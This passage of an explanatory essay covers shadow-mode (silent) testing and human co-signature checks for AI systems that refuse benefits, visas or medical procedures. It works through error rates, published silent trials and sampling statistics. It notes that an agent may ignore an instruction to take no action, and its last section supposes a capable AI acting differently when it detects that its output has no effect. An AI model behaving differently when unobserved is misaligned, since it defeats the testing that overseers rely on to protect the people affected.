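# Shadow-Mode Testing and Dual-Control Approval for AI Systems That Affect Individual Rights

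## Decisions about people and the two checks around an AI system

Government agencies and health insurers decide whether a person gets a benefit, a visa or an operation, and some now use AI systems to score or sort the cases. People who design or regulate such systems often propose two checks. The first is *shadow mode*, which is used before the system has any influence on decisions. The agency or insurer runs the system on live cases but withholds its output from everyone who decides them, so that a wrong output does not affect anyone. The second is *dual control*, which stays in place for as long as the system is in use. A decision takes effect only if both the AI output and an authorised person support it, and the person's recorded approval is called the *co-signature*.

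Both checks matter most when a decision affects someone's rights. In *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), the US Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets the rules for AI in federal agencies, classifies AI as "high-impact" if its output serves as a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. Earlier federal rules had put rights and safety in separate categories, according to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*. The label can apply with or without human oversight, so requiring a person to sign off does not by itself remove it. The uses that OMB presumes to be high-impact include decisions on continued eligibility for benefits, risk assessments of foreigners who want to enter the country, and the control of health-insurance costs.

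*Adverse decisions* need the most care. These decisions take something from a person, deny them something, or expose them to investigation or force. An agency loses money when it wrongly approves a claim, but the claimant may be unable to pay the rent if the agency wrongly refuses it.

### Three examples

The simplest case is a benefit decision, in which an agency refuses a benefit, stops it or demands money back. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, compared income figures from the tax office with the income that people had reported to Centrelink, the social security agency, and a mismatch often led to a debt notice. The scheme matched data and involved no AI, but an AI system could likewise flag something odd in a file that becomes a debt unless a person stops it. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*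 (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the EU's data protection watchdog, cites investigations which found that many staff processed the notices without proper review.

The machine's part is harder to see in visa decisions. Canada's immigration department, IRCC, sorts visitor-visa applications from abroad into tiers of complexity using a decision tree, a model that applies a series of simple tests. For routine files, the system also approves eligibility automatically. An officer then checks whether the applicant is admissible and makes the final decision, according to the Government of Canada's *Uses of technology across the department*. IRCC (2022) states that the system never refuses an application or recommends a refusal. In *Is This Not Enough?*, Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) found a further safeguard in the department's own impact assessment: officers do not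 learn the triage rules or receive the system's analysis.

People disagree about whether the sorting nonetheless affects refusals. New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa* quotes an immigration lawyer who argues that officers become more likely to look for reasons to refuse a file when it arrives flagged as high-risk. This is hard to reconcile with the department's claim that officers never see the analysis, and the same lawyer has found risk-indicator language in officers' notes only a handful of times among thousands of cases. The article adds that no independent review has examined whether the triage system produces uneven outcomes, so for now there is little evidence for either account beyond the statements of the people giving it.

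An older British system shows more clearly how a rating can lead to different treatment. The Home Office graded visa applications red, amber or green, and caseworkers had to spend more time scrutinising those rated red, according to UK Human Rights Blog, in *Government Scraps Immigration “Streaming Tool” before Judicial Review* (2020). A red rating did not automatically mean refusal, but two people with equally good applications could face different levels of scrutiny, and more scrutiny turns up more grounds for refusal. The Home Office denied that the tool discriminated. It dropped the tool in August 2020 after two campaign groups brought a legal challenge, as Euronews reported in *UK to stop using racist visa algorithm after legal challenge* (2020).

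The third example is WISeR, a US programme for traditional Medicare, the federal health insurance mainly for older people. Since 1 January 2026, patients with this cover in six states have needed advance approval for more than a dozen procedures. Private technology companies review the requests and may use AI to do so (Hanson, 2026, *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*). CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, requires a licensed clinician to review every refusal and confirm that the request fails the coverage criteria, which is in effect a co-signature rule. The companies earn a share of the savings from their refusals but lose the payment if a refusal is overturned on appeal (CMS, *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*).

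South Africa's Home Affairs department plans to let machine learning approve or refuse visa applications, with staff stepping in only when the system detects an anomaly, according to ITWeb's *Machine learning gets first say on who gets into SA*. Canada, by contrast, automates only approvals.

### From a score to an adverse decision

These systems commonly produce a number for each case, such as an estimated probability that a claim is ineligible. The agency chooses a *threshold* and attaches a consequence to every case that scores above it. With a threshold of 0.70, a claim that scores 0.71 gets a flag, while a nearly identical claim that scores 0.69 does not. Some agencies instead select as many of the highest-scoring cases as their staff or budget can handle, so the threshold effectively changes with the workload.

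Setting the threshold is a policy choice. A lower threshold flags more ineligible claims, but also more people who did nothing wrong. No statistical method can determine how many wrongly flagged people an agency should accept for each additional ineligible claim it catches.

The consequence of a flag matters as much as the cut-off for raising it. A flag might lead to a request for one more payslip, a full investigation, or a frozen payment. If payments freeze when the flag goes up and an official looks at the file three weeks later, the person has already lost three weeks' income before anyone could refuse to sign. EDPS makes the same point about systems that pick out people for arrest and search, since a suspect whom officers release after a human assessment has still been arrested. For dual control to prevent harm, the co-signature has to come before the first harmful consequence. Delay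 can also cause harm. Hanson reports that hospitals in Washington State told their association in April 2026 that procedures they used to complete in about two weeks now took four to eight weeks just to get approved under WISeR.

### Counting the errors

An invented example makes the errors countable. None of its figures come from a real agency.

An agency decides 10,000 benefit claims. Of these, 500 are truly ineligible and 9,500 are truly eligible. An AI system flags the claims that it scores as ineligible, and the agency refuses a claim if the flag stands. The results fall into four groups:

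| | Truly ineligible | Truly eligible | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 400 | 950 | 1,350 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 8,550 | 8,650 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

"Positive" here means that the system raised a flag, which is bad for the claimant. Immigration officials use the word in the opposite sense when they call an eligibility finding positive. The related terms are defined below.

- A **false positive** is a flag on a claim that is in fact eligible. There are 950. Because each one supports an adverse decision against someone who should not receive one, the term for it from here on is *wrongful flag*.
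- A **false negative** is an ineligible claim that the system lets through. There are 100.
- **Sensitivity** is the share of ineligible claims that the system flags: 400 of 500, or 80%.
- **Specificity** is the share of eligible claims that it leaves alone: 8,550 of 9,500, or 90%.
- **Precision** is the share of flags that are right: 400 of 1,350, or about 30%.
- The **base rate** is the share of all claims that are ineligible, whatever the system makes of them: 500 of 10,000, or 5%.

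A system with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity sounds respectable, and yet seven in ten of its flags are wrong. The cause is the base rate. Eligible claims outnumber ineligible ones by nineteen to one, so a 10% error rate on the large group yields far more flags than an 80% success rate on the small one. In symbols, with sensitivity *s*, specificity *c* and base rate *b*:

precision = *s* × *b* / (*s* × *b* + (1 − *c*) × (1 − *b*))

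With the figures above, precision is 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.095), or 29.6%. If one claim in five were ineligible, the system would raise 1,600 correct flags and 800 wrongful ones, and precision would rise to 67%. If one claim in a hundred were ineligible, it would raise 80 correct flags and 990 wrongful ones, and precision would fall below 8%. These calculations hold sensitivity and specificity fixed, but in practice both tend to shift when the mix of cases changes. An agency that buys a system because of its results elsewhere therefore knows little about how many of its own claimants the system will wrongly flag.

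People easily confuse specificity with precision. At 90% specificity, an eligible claimant has a one-in-ten chance of being wrongly flagged, but seven in ten flagged files here belong to eligible claimants. An official who thinks "90% specificity" means that nine flags in ten are right will sign off on them with far too much confidence.

Overall accuracy is even less useful. The system gets 8,950 of the 10,000 claims right, or 89.5%, while a system that never flagged anyone would get 95% right.

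Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a stricter setting has 60% sensitivity and 97% specificity. The system then flags 300 ineligible claims and 285 eligible ones, so about half of its flags are correct, and it misses 200 ineligible claims, up from 100. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much a wrongful refusal harms a claimant and how much a wrongful payment costs the agency.

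The table is possible only because the example stipulates which claims are ineligible. A real agency has to establish the *ground truth*, the correct answer in each case, independently of the AI output, which is often expensive. Without it, the agency knows only the totals on the right of the table, not how they split between eligible and ineligible claims. WISeR is in roughly this position. A study summarised by HealthDay in *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) found that in WISeR's first six months, use of the services under review fell in the six states relative to the rest of the country, by 15.0% for epidural steroid injections and by 19.5% for the other services. Hannah Neprash, one of the study's two authors, said the key question was whether the care not received was wasteful or necessary, and that they could not yet answer it.

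### The order of the stages

An AI system subject to both checks goes through four stages: a test on old data, shadow mode, a pilot, and live use under dual control.

Developers first test the system on closed cases and compare its output with what is recorded in the files, because this is inexpensive and affects nobody. *STEP* (2026), a paper on AI for examining tissue samples, explains that such studies can show how well a model separates one kind of case from another in existing datasets, but cannot fully establish that the whole system will work on new cases in its intended setting. Old data can also make a model look better than it is through *leakage*, where the test includes information that nobody had when the decision was made.

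In shadow mode, the developers freeze the system and feed it live cases as they arrive. Medicine calls this a silent trial, and *STEP* cites a review that found 75 of them across 16 countries. The method also works outside medicine. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, wanted to give rental assistance to the tenants most likely to become homeless. Researchers trained a model on the data available at 1 September 2022 and had it list 100 people at risk, while the county went on distributing money as before. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) reports that 22 of the 100 used homelessness services over the next twelve months. That 22% precision is lower than in the invented example, but it may be good enough for this purpose, because a wrong entry on the list would have given rent money to someone who was going to stay housed anyway. In a system that refuses benefits, the same precision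 would mean that 78 of every 100 people flagged were flagged wrongly.

A *pilot* is a limited live use in which the output influences real decisions. It is the first stage at which a wrongful flag can harm someone, and the first at which anyone can observe how officials react to the output, since in shadow mode the people deciding the cases never see it. *Preventing Eviction-Caused Homelessness through ML-Informed Distribution of Rental Assistance* (2024) describes the next step planned in Allegheny, a randomised trial against the existing process. The trial would also test whether rental assistance prevents homelessness at all, which cannot be tested in shadow mode.

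Live use comes last. This order is not specific to decisions about people. *Phorecaster365* (2026) proposes the same sequence for forecasting pharmaceutical sales: replayed old data, shadow operation, a bounded pilot, and then governed live use. A component that fails an assessment can be sent back to an earlier stage. This also seems the right rule for a system that refuses benefits, because a change in the law or in who applies can make last year's shadow results worthless.

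### What each check is meant to catch

Shadow mode is meant to reveal a system's errors in aggregate before they affect anyone. If the agency in the example had run its system in shadow mode over the 10,000 claims and established the ground truth, it would have found the 950 wrongful flags before any of those people lost a payment. It could then have raised the threshold, repaired the model or dropped it. However, an official could not tell from the resulting error rate whether the flag on a particular file was wrong.

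Dual control is meant to catch that single error in a live case. Each of the 1,350 flagged claims goes to an official, and the refusal takes effect only if she signs. She prevents a wrongful refusal each time she declines to sign one. Dual control does not catch the 100 ineligible claims that the system missed, because she reviews only flagged claims, and it can add errors when she declines to sign a correct refusal. If she signs everything, all 950 wrongful refusals take effect with her signature.

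Dual control in this strict sense is less common than the phrase "a human decides" suggests. A Canadian officer can refuse a visa without any supporting AI output, so that decision is purely human. WISeR comes closer to dual control because a clinician has to confirm a refusal before it takes effect. Critics quoted in TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* doubt that this is enough, because busy clinicians frequently defer to the AI.

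Agencies may be tempted to skimp on one check because they have the other. EDPS warns that organisations may neglect thorough testing on the assumption that the people reviewing the output will catch whatever is wrong. But neglecting testing can make the reviewers' job harder. In the example, a shadow run might have led the agency to choose the stricter setting. The officials would then have to find 285 eligible claims in a pile of 585, instead of 950 in a pile of 1,350 at the original threshold, and would have more than twice as long for each file.

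## How a shadow run is carried out

Shadow mode works only if the system's output stays hidden from everyone who can influence the live cases, including managers. If a manager sends the high-scoring files to the strictest official, the score influences decisions even though that official never sees it.

### Where the method comes from, and what it is not

*Shadow mode deployments*, a post by the software blogger nlathia, describes three settings for a system that makes decisions. When the system is off, it only returns a default answer. When it is on, it does its work and other software acts on the result. In shadow mode, it does all the work and logs every decision, but still returns the default answer. The post's example is a set of classifiers that decided which customer messages could get an automatic reply. The team had trained them on old messages with unreliable labels, so it let them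 choose replies to live messages, sent none of those replies, and checked a sample by hand. Within days it knew the classifiers' precision and sensitivity. An agency should not expect results this quickly, because an official may wait weeks for the payslips that settle a claim, while anyone can see at once whether a reply suits a message.

The idea behind shadow runs is older than machine learning. Organisations replacing their payroll software have long kept relying on the old system for a few months while the new one processed the same records, a practice known as parallel running. Web companies later adopted the "dark launch", in which real traffic passes through a new feature that users cannot yet see. Facebook did this with its chat feature in 2008, mainly to find out whether its servers could handle the load. The results of both practices are easier to judge than those of a shadow run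 on benefit claims. Staff can work out the correct pay from the contract, and engineers can see whether a server handles the load. The AI output on a benefit claim would most obviously be compared with the official's decision, which may itself be wrong.

Several other kinds of test resemble shadow mode, but most of them let the output affect people:

| Method | Cases | Does the output affect decisions? | What it can answer |
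|---|---|---|---|
| Test on old data | Closed | No | Can the model tell eligible from ineligible claims in existing records? |
| Shadow mode | Live | No | How often would the whole system be wrong on the cases now arriving? |
| Pilot | Live, in limited number | Yes | What do officials do with the output? |
| Staged release | Live, a growing share | Yes | Does anything go wrong as use expands? |
| A/B test | Live, divided at random | Yes, for at least one group | Does one version lead to different results from another? |

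A staged release might start with 5% of cases and rise to 100% if nothing breaks. An A/B test compares two versions and ends when one proves better. nlathia complains that teams call a staged release an "experiment", and this confusion matters more in government than in customer service. If an agency switches a system on for 5% of claimants and calls it a test, those claimants can still lose their benefits.

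*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) separates the methods in much the same way for large language models (LLMs), which generate text, in clinical and research software. It suggests shadow running for high-risk uses. Where the output influences users, it suggests a limited release with close monitoring and stopping criteria that the organisation sets beforehand.

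Shadow mode is easy to confuse with a test on old data because neither affects decisions. According to *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities*, a test on data from elsewhere shows whether a fixed model still works on new patients or in new hospitals. A shadow run also shows whether the data arrive reliably, whether different information is missing in real time, and whether delays or the number of alerts make the system impractical.

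### Freezing the system and feeding it live cases

Before the run starts, the developers fix the model, its threshold and every step that prepares the data. If they keep adjusting these, the final error rate won't describe any single system. Freezing is harder with an LLM hosted by an outside company. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* notes that providers release new versions, organisations rewrite their prompts, and the documents the model draws on change. *From task-specific networks to foundation models in diabetes care* therefore recommends that researchers state the exact version and date, and that anyone who deploys the model evaluate it again after an update.

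The LLM framework summarises an objection to freezing from Rosenthal and colleagues, who think that testing a fixed model once makes little sense when systems keep changing after deployment. They would allow updates during a trial, with continuous monitoring. Freezing still seems the better choice for a system that can cause someone to lose a benefit. The agency can run an updated version in shadow next to the old one, on the same cases, and it will know which version made which mistake.

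The frozen system must then receive data in the same form and at the same moment as it would in live use. Corbin, Maclay and colleagues (2023) did this in *DEPLOYR* with 12 models that predict laboratory test results at Stanford Health Care. A clinician's click in the hospital's record software triggered a model, which then collected the patient's current data. The researchers had trained the models on a research copy of the records, several processing steps removed from the live ones. Performance on live cases differed from the estimates on old data, and the researchers recommend basing the final deployment decision on the live figures.

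Corbin and colleagues also describe leakage that occurs when researchers select test cases using a fact that emerges only later. A benefits agency would make this mistake if it tested a system only on claims that reached a decision, because in live use the system would also score claims that people later withdraw.

### Hiding the output and keeping the log

*A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research‐Part 4* describes a silent stage in which no output enters the medical record. An agency can do the equivalent by keeping scores out of the case file and any software that sorts the queue. It is safer to store them where only the evaluation team can open them.

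The log has to record what the system did with every case, including the ones it failed to process. The paper *STEP* describes software that three institutions have used for silent trials of a model that predicts a gene mutation from tissue images. The software stores the model version, score, timing and any error for each image. It also recognises images it has already submitted, so searching the same period again does not count a case twice. The results should include failures, because if a system cannot read 8% of the files and the team drops them, the error rate covers only the files it could read.

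The log must also include the official's own decision and often an outcome that is known only much later. The Stanford software goes back to the records to find such outcomes. For a model that predicts whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days, it would wait until the outcome is known and then attach it to the original prediction. Some outcomes never become visible, which limits what any shadow run can show.

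### Deciding who was right

Once the log holds both decisions, the team can see where they differ. The diabetes paper says silent trials should report how often the model and the clinicians agree and how often clinicians override the model. Shadow mode as defined above has no override rate, because clinicians cannot override an output they have not seen. Agreement can be measured, but it is weak evidence that an AI system decides well, because a system that copied every mistake the officials made would agree with them perfectly.

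When the two decisions conflict, someone therefore has to adjudicate by establishing the ground truth. *High Time for Pathology AI* lists several ways to do this in pathology: expert consensus, additional laboratory tests, or what later happened to the patient. An agency could have two experienced officials each decide the claim independently, using the full file, or obtain fresh bank records. The adjudicators should not know which answer came from the machine, or they may favour one side.

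They also need a random sample of the cases where the system and the official agreed, because both can make the same mistake. Suppose they agreed on 8,000 approvals, and adjudicators re-examine 400 of these and find four ineligible claims. That 1% rate suggests about 80 ineligible claims among the 8,000, but with only four errors in the sample, the true total could plausibly be anywhere from about 20 to 200. Adjudicators should check a larger sample of the cases where both would refuse, or all of them, because a mistake there would deny an eligible person the benefit and no disagreement would draw attention to it.

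The team then breaks the results down by group, for instance by age, disability or first language. For claimants, the most important figure is the share of eligible people in each group whom the system flags. A system that flags 10% of eligible claimants overall could be flagging about 9% of most claimants but 25% of a group that makes up one claimant in twenty.

### Setting the pass mark beforehand

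A silent run at Great Ormond Street, a children's hospital in London, shows why the agency should write down its pass criteria before it sees any results. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* (Rigny, Biggart and colleagues, 2026) tested a model that predicted whether a child would have a short or a long stay. The model was right in 88% of cases on old data but in only 77.6% of 1,052 live admissions over six months in 2024, so its error rate rose from 12% to about 22%. Yet the paper describes the silent results as consistent with the earlier tests.

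A result of 77.6% may be good enough for planning beds. But people who have spent two years building a system will find it easy to treat almost any result as what they hoped for, unless they committed to a number beforehand. A benefits agency could set a maximum rate of wrongful flags in every group, a minimum precision, and a maximum share of files that the system fails to process. It should also decide what happens if the system fails to meet one of these limits, and who has the power to stop the system.

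Ordinary cases may not contain the inputs that cause the worst failures. The orthopaedic guide therefore requires teams to document stress tests before the next stage, such as tests on images badly distorted by metal implants. An agency might test its system on illegible scans, or on a claimant with eleven employers in one year.

### Blocking the actions of AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that plans several steps and uses tools such as databases, email or a web browser. Testers have to block its external actions as well as hide its final recommendation, because it may write to the claimant or change a record before making that recommendation. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists controls that apply when an agent acts, including permission gates, which check whether it may use a tool, and sandboxes, which isolate the tool from real systems.

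For a shadow run, the gate would let the agent read a case file but block and log any attempt to send a letter, make a payment or edit a record. An instruction in the prompt to take no action is a weaker safeguard, because the agent may not follow it. Reading can also have effects, as when some credit checks leave a trace on the person's record, so the testers need to check each tool for such effects.

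Because a shadow run blocks the agent's messages, an agent that tries to ask a claimant for a missing payslip will not receive one. The testers can end the case there, or give the agent an invented reply and see what it does next. The log should mark everything after the invented reply as simulated, since it no longer shows how the agent handles the claimant's actual case.

### The kidney trial in Toronto

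One of the clearest published examples of a silent trial that exposed a fault comes from the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) tested a model that was supposed to predict from an early ultrasound whether an infant with hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney caused by poor drainage, would need surgery. The swelling goes away by itself in some children, while others need an operation. Doctors usually follow these children with ultrasound scans for several years and sometimes add painful tests.

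The researchers had trained the model on 1,643 kidney scans from 294 patients. On a random fifth of these scans, it reached an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.90. AUROC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen obstructed kidney than to a randomly chosen unobstructed one. A perfect model scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5.

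The silent trial ran from August to December 2020. Clinicians treated the children as usual without seeing the predictions, while a separate research team ran the model on the scans from each visit. The team later recorded which children had surgery and used this as the ground truth, although the decision to operate also depends on the surgeon's judgement and the family's wishes.

The model's AUROC on 523 new scans was 0.50. The researchers had chosen the threshold beforehand, aiming for 90% sensitivity, and at that threshold the model flagged every scan. Its sensitivity was therefore 100%, but its specificity was zero because it wrongly flagged all 387 scans of unobstructed kidneys.

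The team first suspected that the patients had changed. The new children were younger, averaging 35 weeks compared with 61, and a larger share of the obstructed kidneys were on the right side. But a model that accounted for age and side reached only 0.51. Blanking out either age or side raised this to at most 0.57.

The main cause was the image file format. The training images were processed JPEGs, which lose some detail when compressed, while the new ones were PNGs, which do not. Applying the same preparation steps to the new images did not help, but when the researchers also saved them as JPEGs and reloaded them, the AUROC rose to 0.85. Testing on the random fifth of the old data could not have revealed this fault, because those images came from the same collection as the training images.

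The 0.85 came from the same scans the team had used to find the fault, so they needed to test the model again on new scans. They retrained it on the original data and the data from the first silent trial, then ran a second silent trial with 711 scans from 202 new patients. The AUROC was 0.91, or 0.92 for a version that used only the image.

Despite these figures, about four in five of the repaired model's flags would have been wrong. At its threshold, the model had 97% sensitivity and 54% specificity. Only 75 of the 711 scans showed an obstructed kidney, so it would have raised about 73 correct flags and about 290 false ones. Kwong and colleagues set the threshold low on purpose, because a missed obstruction is particularly harmful and a clinician can respond to a doubtful flag with another scan.

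In the trial, a prediction took less than a minute. The team also asked families about the use of AI in their care. Of 44 respondents, 68% supported it, and some of the others worried that it would replace their conversations with the doctor.

### What other silent trials measured

*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* suggests that many teams check less than Toronto did. The review narrowed 891 articles published between 2015 and 2025 to the 75 silent trials mentioned earlier. The papers overwhelmingly reported technical measures such as AUROC, precision and sensitivity. Far fewer reported checking the outputs against a clinical ground truth on site, and those that did varied greatly in how thorough they were. The papers also included relatively little about how staff would work with the system.

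Calculating an AUROC requires correct answers to compare with the system's outputs. Many studies could still report one without verifying the answers because a team can treat whatever the records contain, such as a diagnosis code, as correct. A benefits agency that treated its own past refusals as correct would be measuring how well the system imitates its officials.

The main complaint in the *Nature Health* review is that no formal guidelines exist for these trials, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026). Lana Tikhomirov, the review's corresponding author, said that some studies used measures with no clinical value and others reported the bare minimum.

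The Collaboration for Translational Artificial Intelligence Trials (CANAIRI), an international consortium, is trying to write the missing guidance on silent trials. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, in context*, introduced the project and argued that hospitals use silent trials too rarely and too narrowly. A silent trial can also help a hospital choose its risk thresholds, test data security, check fairness among its own patients and involve those patients in the evaluation. Melissa McCradden, who leads CANAIRI, would like hospitals to be required to run silent trials before they adopt AI tools.

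McCradden also co-authored both the Toronto trial and the scoping review, so much of the case for silent trials comes from one circle of researchers. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026), by a different group, likewise calls this intermediate stage "conceptually unsettled". The review covers clinical AI after development more broadly and includes only 18 studies, some of them silent evaluations.

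### How many cases are enough

A run without a single wrongful flag does not prove that the system never makes one. Suppose the true rate of wrongful flags among eligible claims is *p*. If errors occur independently, the chance of seeing none in *n* eligible claims is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest rate still compatible with a clean result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3 / *n*

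Statisticians call this the rule of three. To show that a system wrongly flags fewer than 1 in 1,000 eligible claims, an agency therefore needs about 3,000 eligible claims with no wrongful flags. This standard is demanding, since at 1 in 1,000 the system in the earlier invented example would have raised nine or ten wrongful flags instead of 950.

A system with a true rate of 1 wrongful flag in 2,000 eligible claims, twice as good as the standard requires, has only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 without one. A larger run can support the same conclusion even if the system makes a wrongful flag or two. It needs about 4,750 eligible claims to allow for one and about 6,300 to allow for two. The agency has to choose the size of the run and the number of wrongful flags allowed in advance. If it starts with 3,000 claims and extends the run whenever a wrongful flag turns up, it gives the system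 several chances to pass and can no longer claim 95% confidence.

Small groups need much longer runs. To get the same assurance for a group that makes up 5% of eligible claims, the agency needs 3,000 eligible claims from that group, or about 60,000 overall. At 9,500 eligible claims a month, that would take more than six months. A single month would bring in 475 from the group, and a clean result on those would show only that the rate is below about 1 in 160.

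A perfect score in a small group is weak evidence, as the Toronto figures show. In the second silent trial the model caught every obstructed kidney among the girls, but there were only six such scans. The paper still gives a confidence interval of 100% to 100%. The rule of three is too crude for so few cases, but the exact formula puts the 95% upper limit on the miss rate at 39%, because a model that missed that share of obstructed kidneys in girls would still have about a 5% chance of getting all six right.

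Independence is also a strong assumption. The Toronto team counted repeated scans of the same child as separate cases, which makes the sample look more informative than it is. In a benefits agency, one large employer that reports wages in the wrong format could trigger hundreds of wrongful flags in a week, and a run of 3,000 claims that missed that week would show none of them.

Adjudicators need to examine only the flagged files among the 60,000 to count wrongful flags, plus a sample of the rest to estimate how many claims were eligible. The main drawback of a long run is therefore the delay.

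### Shadow runs in public agencies

Almost all of this evidence comes from hospitals. Few public agencies seem to have published the results of a shadow run on decisions about individuals, though Allegheny County did so for its rental-assistance test. No comparable results appear to be public for Canada's visa triage, police facial recognition or the systems of large benefits agencies. Some of the agencies responsible may have run such tests, but applicants and courts cannot weigh unpublished results.

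Canada could run a shadow test fairly easily. The triage system would record which routine files it would have approved, while officers decided eligibility on all of them without knowing what it had recorded. The department could then have other officers decide the files on which the system and the first officers differed.

Police facial recognition is harder to test in shadow mode. The software compares passers-by with a watchlist and alerts officers to possible matches. If the force withholds an alert, officers don't stop the person, so they don't find out who it was. The force can add volunteers to the watchlist and have them walk through the crowd to measure how often the system recognises people on the list. When the system flags a stranger, testers can check the match only by comparing the camera image with the watchlist photograph.

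## What a shadow run can and cannot show

After a good shadow run, an agency will be tempted to reason that the system passed, so it is safe to use. Take "safe" to mean that the agency will not wrongly refuse more eligible people with the system than it does without it. The conclusion then depends on three premises:

1. The run counted the system's errors correctly.
2. The system will make errors at about the same rate once officials act on its output.
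3. Officials who see the output will decide at least as well as they did without it.

With enough checking, a shadow run can give an accurate count of the system's errors. It gives only partial evidence that the error rate will last, and no evidence about what officials will do with the output.

### Finding out which flags were right

Comparing the system's output with what officials decided is easy but shows little about how often the system is right. Suppose officials get 5% of 10,000 claims wrong, and the system agrees with them on 95%. The system could have made anywhere from no errors, if it disagreed with officials on exactly the claims they got wrong, to 1,000, if it repeated all 500 of their mistakes and added 500 of its own.

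A completed investigation is a better standard, but agencies investigate only the cases that someone chose to pursue. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues named this problem *selective labels* in 2017. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) describes encountering it as a student, when he advised a company that made very small loans. When an officer had approved a loan that the AI system would have refused, D'Amour could look up whether the borrower defaulted, but when an officer had refused an application that the system would have approved, there was no loan to check. Defaults hurt the lender, who notices them, while a wrongful refusal mostly hurts the applicant and leaves no trace in the lender's records.

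The invented benefits agency shows how large the gap can be. Its system flagged 1,350 of 10,000 claims in shadow mode. This time, assume that nobody knows how many of them are truly ineligible. Officers could not see the flags, but they investigated 300 of these claims for reasons of their own and found 180 ineligible. It would be easy to report a precision of 180 out of 300, or 60%. But officers tend to investigate the claims that look most suspicious, so the 300 say little about the other 1,050. If every one of those was eligible, only the 180 flags were right. If every one was ineligible, 1,230 were right:

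lowest possible precision = 180 / 1,350 = 13%

highest possible precision = (180 + 1,050) / 1,350 = 91%

These bounds are 78 percentage points apart because nobody investigated 78% of the flags. A longer run would not narrow the gap if officers kept choosing cases in the same way.

A random audit narrows the range of possible precision. Suppose the agency picks 200 of the remaining 1,050 flagged claims at random, investigates them fully and finds 42 ineligible, or 21%. At that rate, about 220 of the 1,050 are ineligible. Adding the 180 already found makes about 400 correct flags out of 1,350, a precision of about 30%. Because the audit covers only 200 claims, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 27%, which puts precision between roughly 25% and 34%. If the agency had relied on the 60% figure, it would have expected 540 wrongful flags instead of the roughly 950 estimated from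 the audit.

The audit works only if the claims are chosen at random and the auditors reach an answer on nearly all of them. If 20 of the 200 files were left unresolved, they would represent about 105 of the 1,050 claims and add about eight points of uncertainty that no calculation could remove. Difficult files are also the most likely to be left unresolved.

Where new investigations are impossible, researchers can sometimes use differences between decision-makers. If cases reach strict and lenient bail judges more or less by chance, the people the lenient judge released give some idea of what would have happened if the strict judge had released the people he or she held. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, list a 2018 paper by Kleinberg and colleagues among the studies that use this method. The method may not suit a benefits agency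 where supervisors give the hardest files to the most experienced officials.

Selective labels can also mislead an agency about the base rate. *AI as an intervention* (Joshi, Urteaga and colleagues, 2025) discusses AI that looks for structural heart disease in an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. Doctors need a heart ultrasound to diagnose the disease. An ultrasound costs about 20 times as much as an ECG, so the correct answer is known only for patients whose doctor ordered one. The disease is presumably more common among these patients than among everyone who has an ECG. If so, the model would have lower precision as a general screening tool than in the test. A benefits agency faces the same problem if it tests a system on claims that officers already found suspicious and then runs it on every claim.

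### Whether the error rate will last

A shadow run detects changes that do not depend on anyone's reaction to the output. For example, one exposed the image-format fault in the Toronto kidney trial. Corbin and colleagues report that in the silent run at Stanford, all 12 models had AUROCs 0.01 to 0.08 lower on live cases than on old data. The model for sodium tests fell from 0.79 to 0.71.

Once officials act on a system's output, they can change the cases it is supposed to predict. Perdomo and colleagues named this effect *performative prediction* in 2020. A model's real error rate is its error on the cases that arise when it is in use. A shadow run measures the model's error on cases that arise while nobody sees the output, so the two rates can differ even if the agency runs the test perfectly.

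Sometimes the reaction makes the system look better than it is. Suppose the invented agency goes live and sends every flagged claimant a letter demanding payslips within 14 days. One in five of the 950 eligible claimants misses the deadline, and the agency records these 190 claims as ineligible. Its files now show 590 correct flags out of 1,350, so measured precision has risen from 30% to 44%, although the model has not improved. The increase comes from counting eligible people who lost their claims because of the letters as correct predictions.

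Acting on a system's predictions can also make a good system look bad. Corbin and colleagues describe such models as "victims of their own success". In Allegheny County, 22 of the 100 tenants on the model's list later used homelessness services. If the county had paid those tenants' rent and the payments had worked, fewer would have used the services, and the list would have looked less accurate.

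Live use also changes which facts enter the records. The Stanford models predict laboratory results so that doctors can skip tests whose outcome is obvious. If doctors skip those tests, the most predictable results never enter the data. Officials in a benefits agency might likewise stop asking low-scoring claimants for payslips. After a year, the agency would have good evidence only on the people it suspected. Corbin and colleagues warn that retraining a model on such data without correcting for this feedback can do more harm than good.

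People's reactions may not last either. Sloan, Naufal and Caspers (2025), in *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes*, studied a large Texas county that introduced a pretrial risk assessment overnight. Releases without a cash payment rose by 6.5% and pretrial detention fell by 8.5%, but neither effect persisted beyond two months. Judges don't see the scores in a shadow run, so it would have missed this change in their behaviour. A six-week pilot would have ended too soon to show that the change was temporary.

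A capable AI system may also behave differently if it can tell that its output has no effect.

### What officials do with the output

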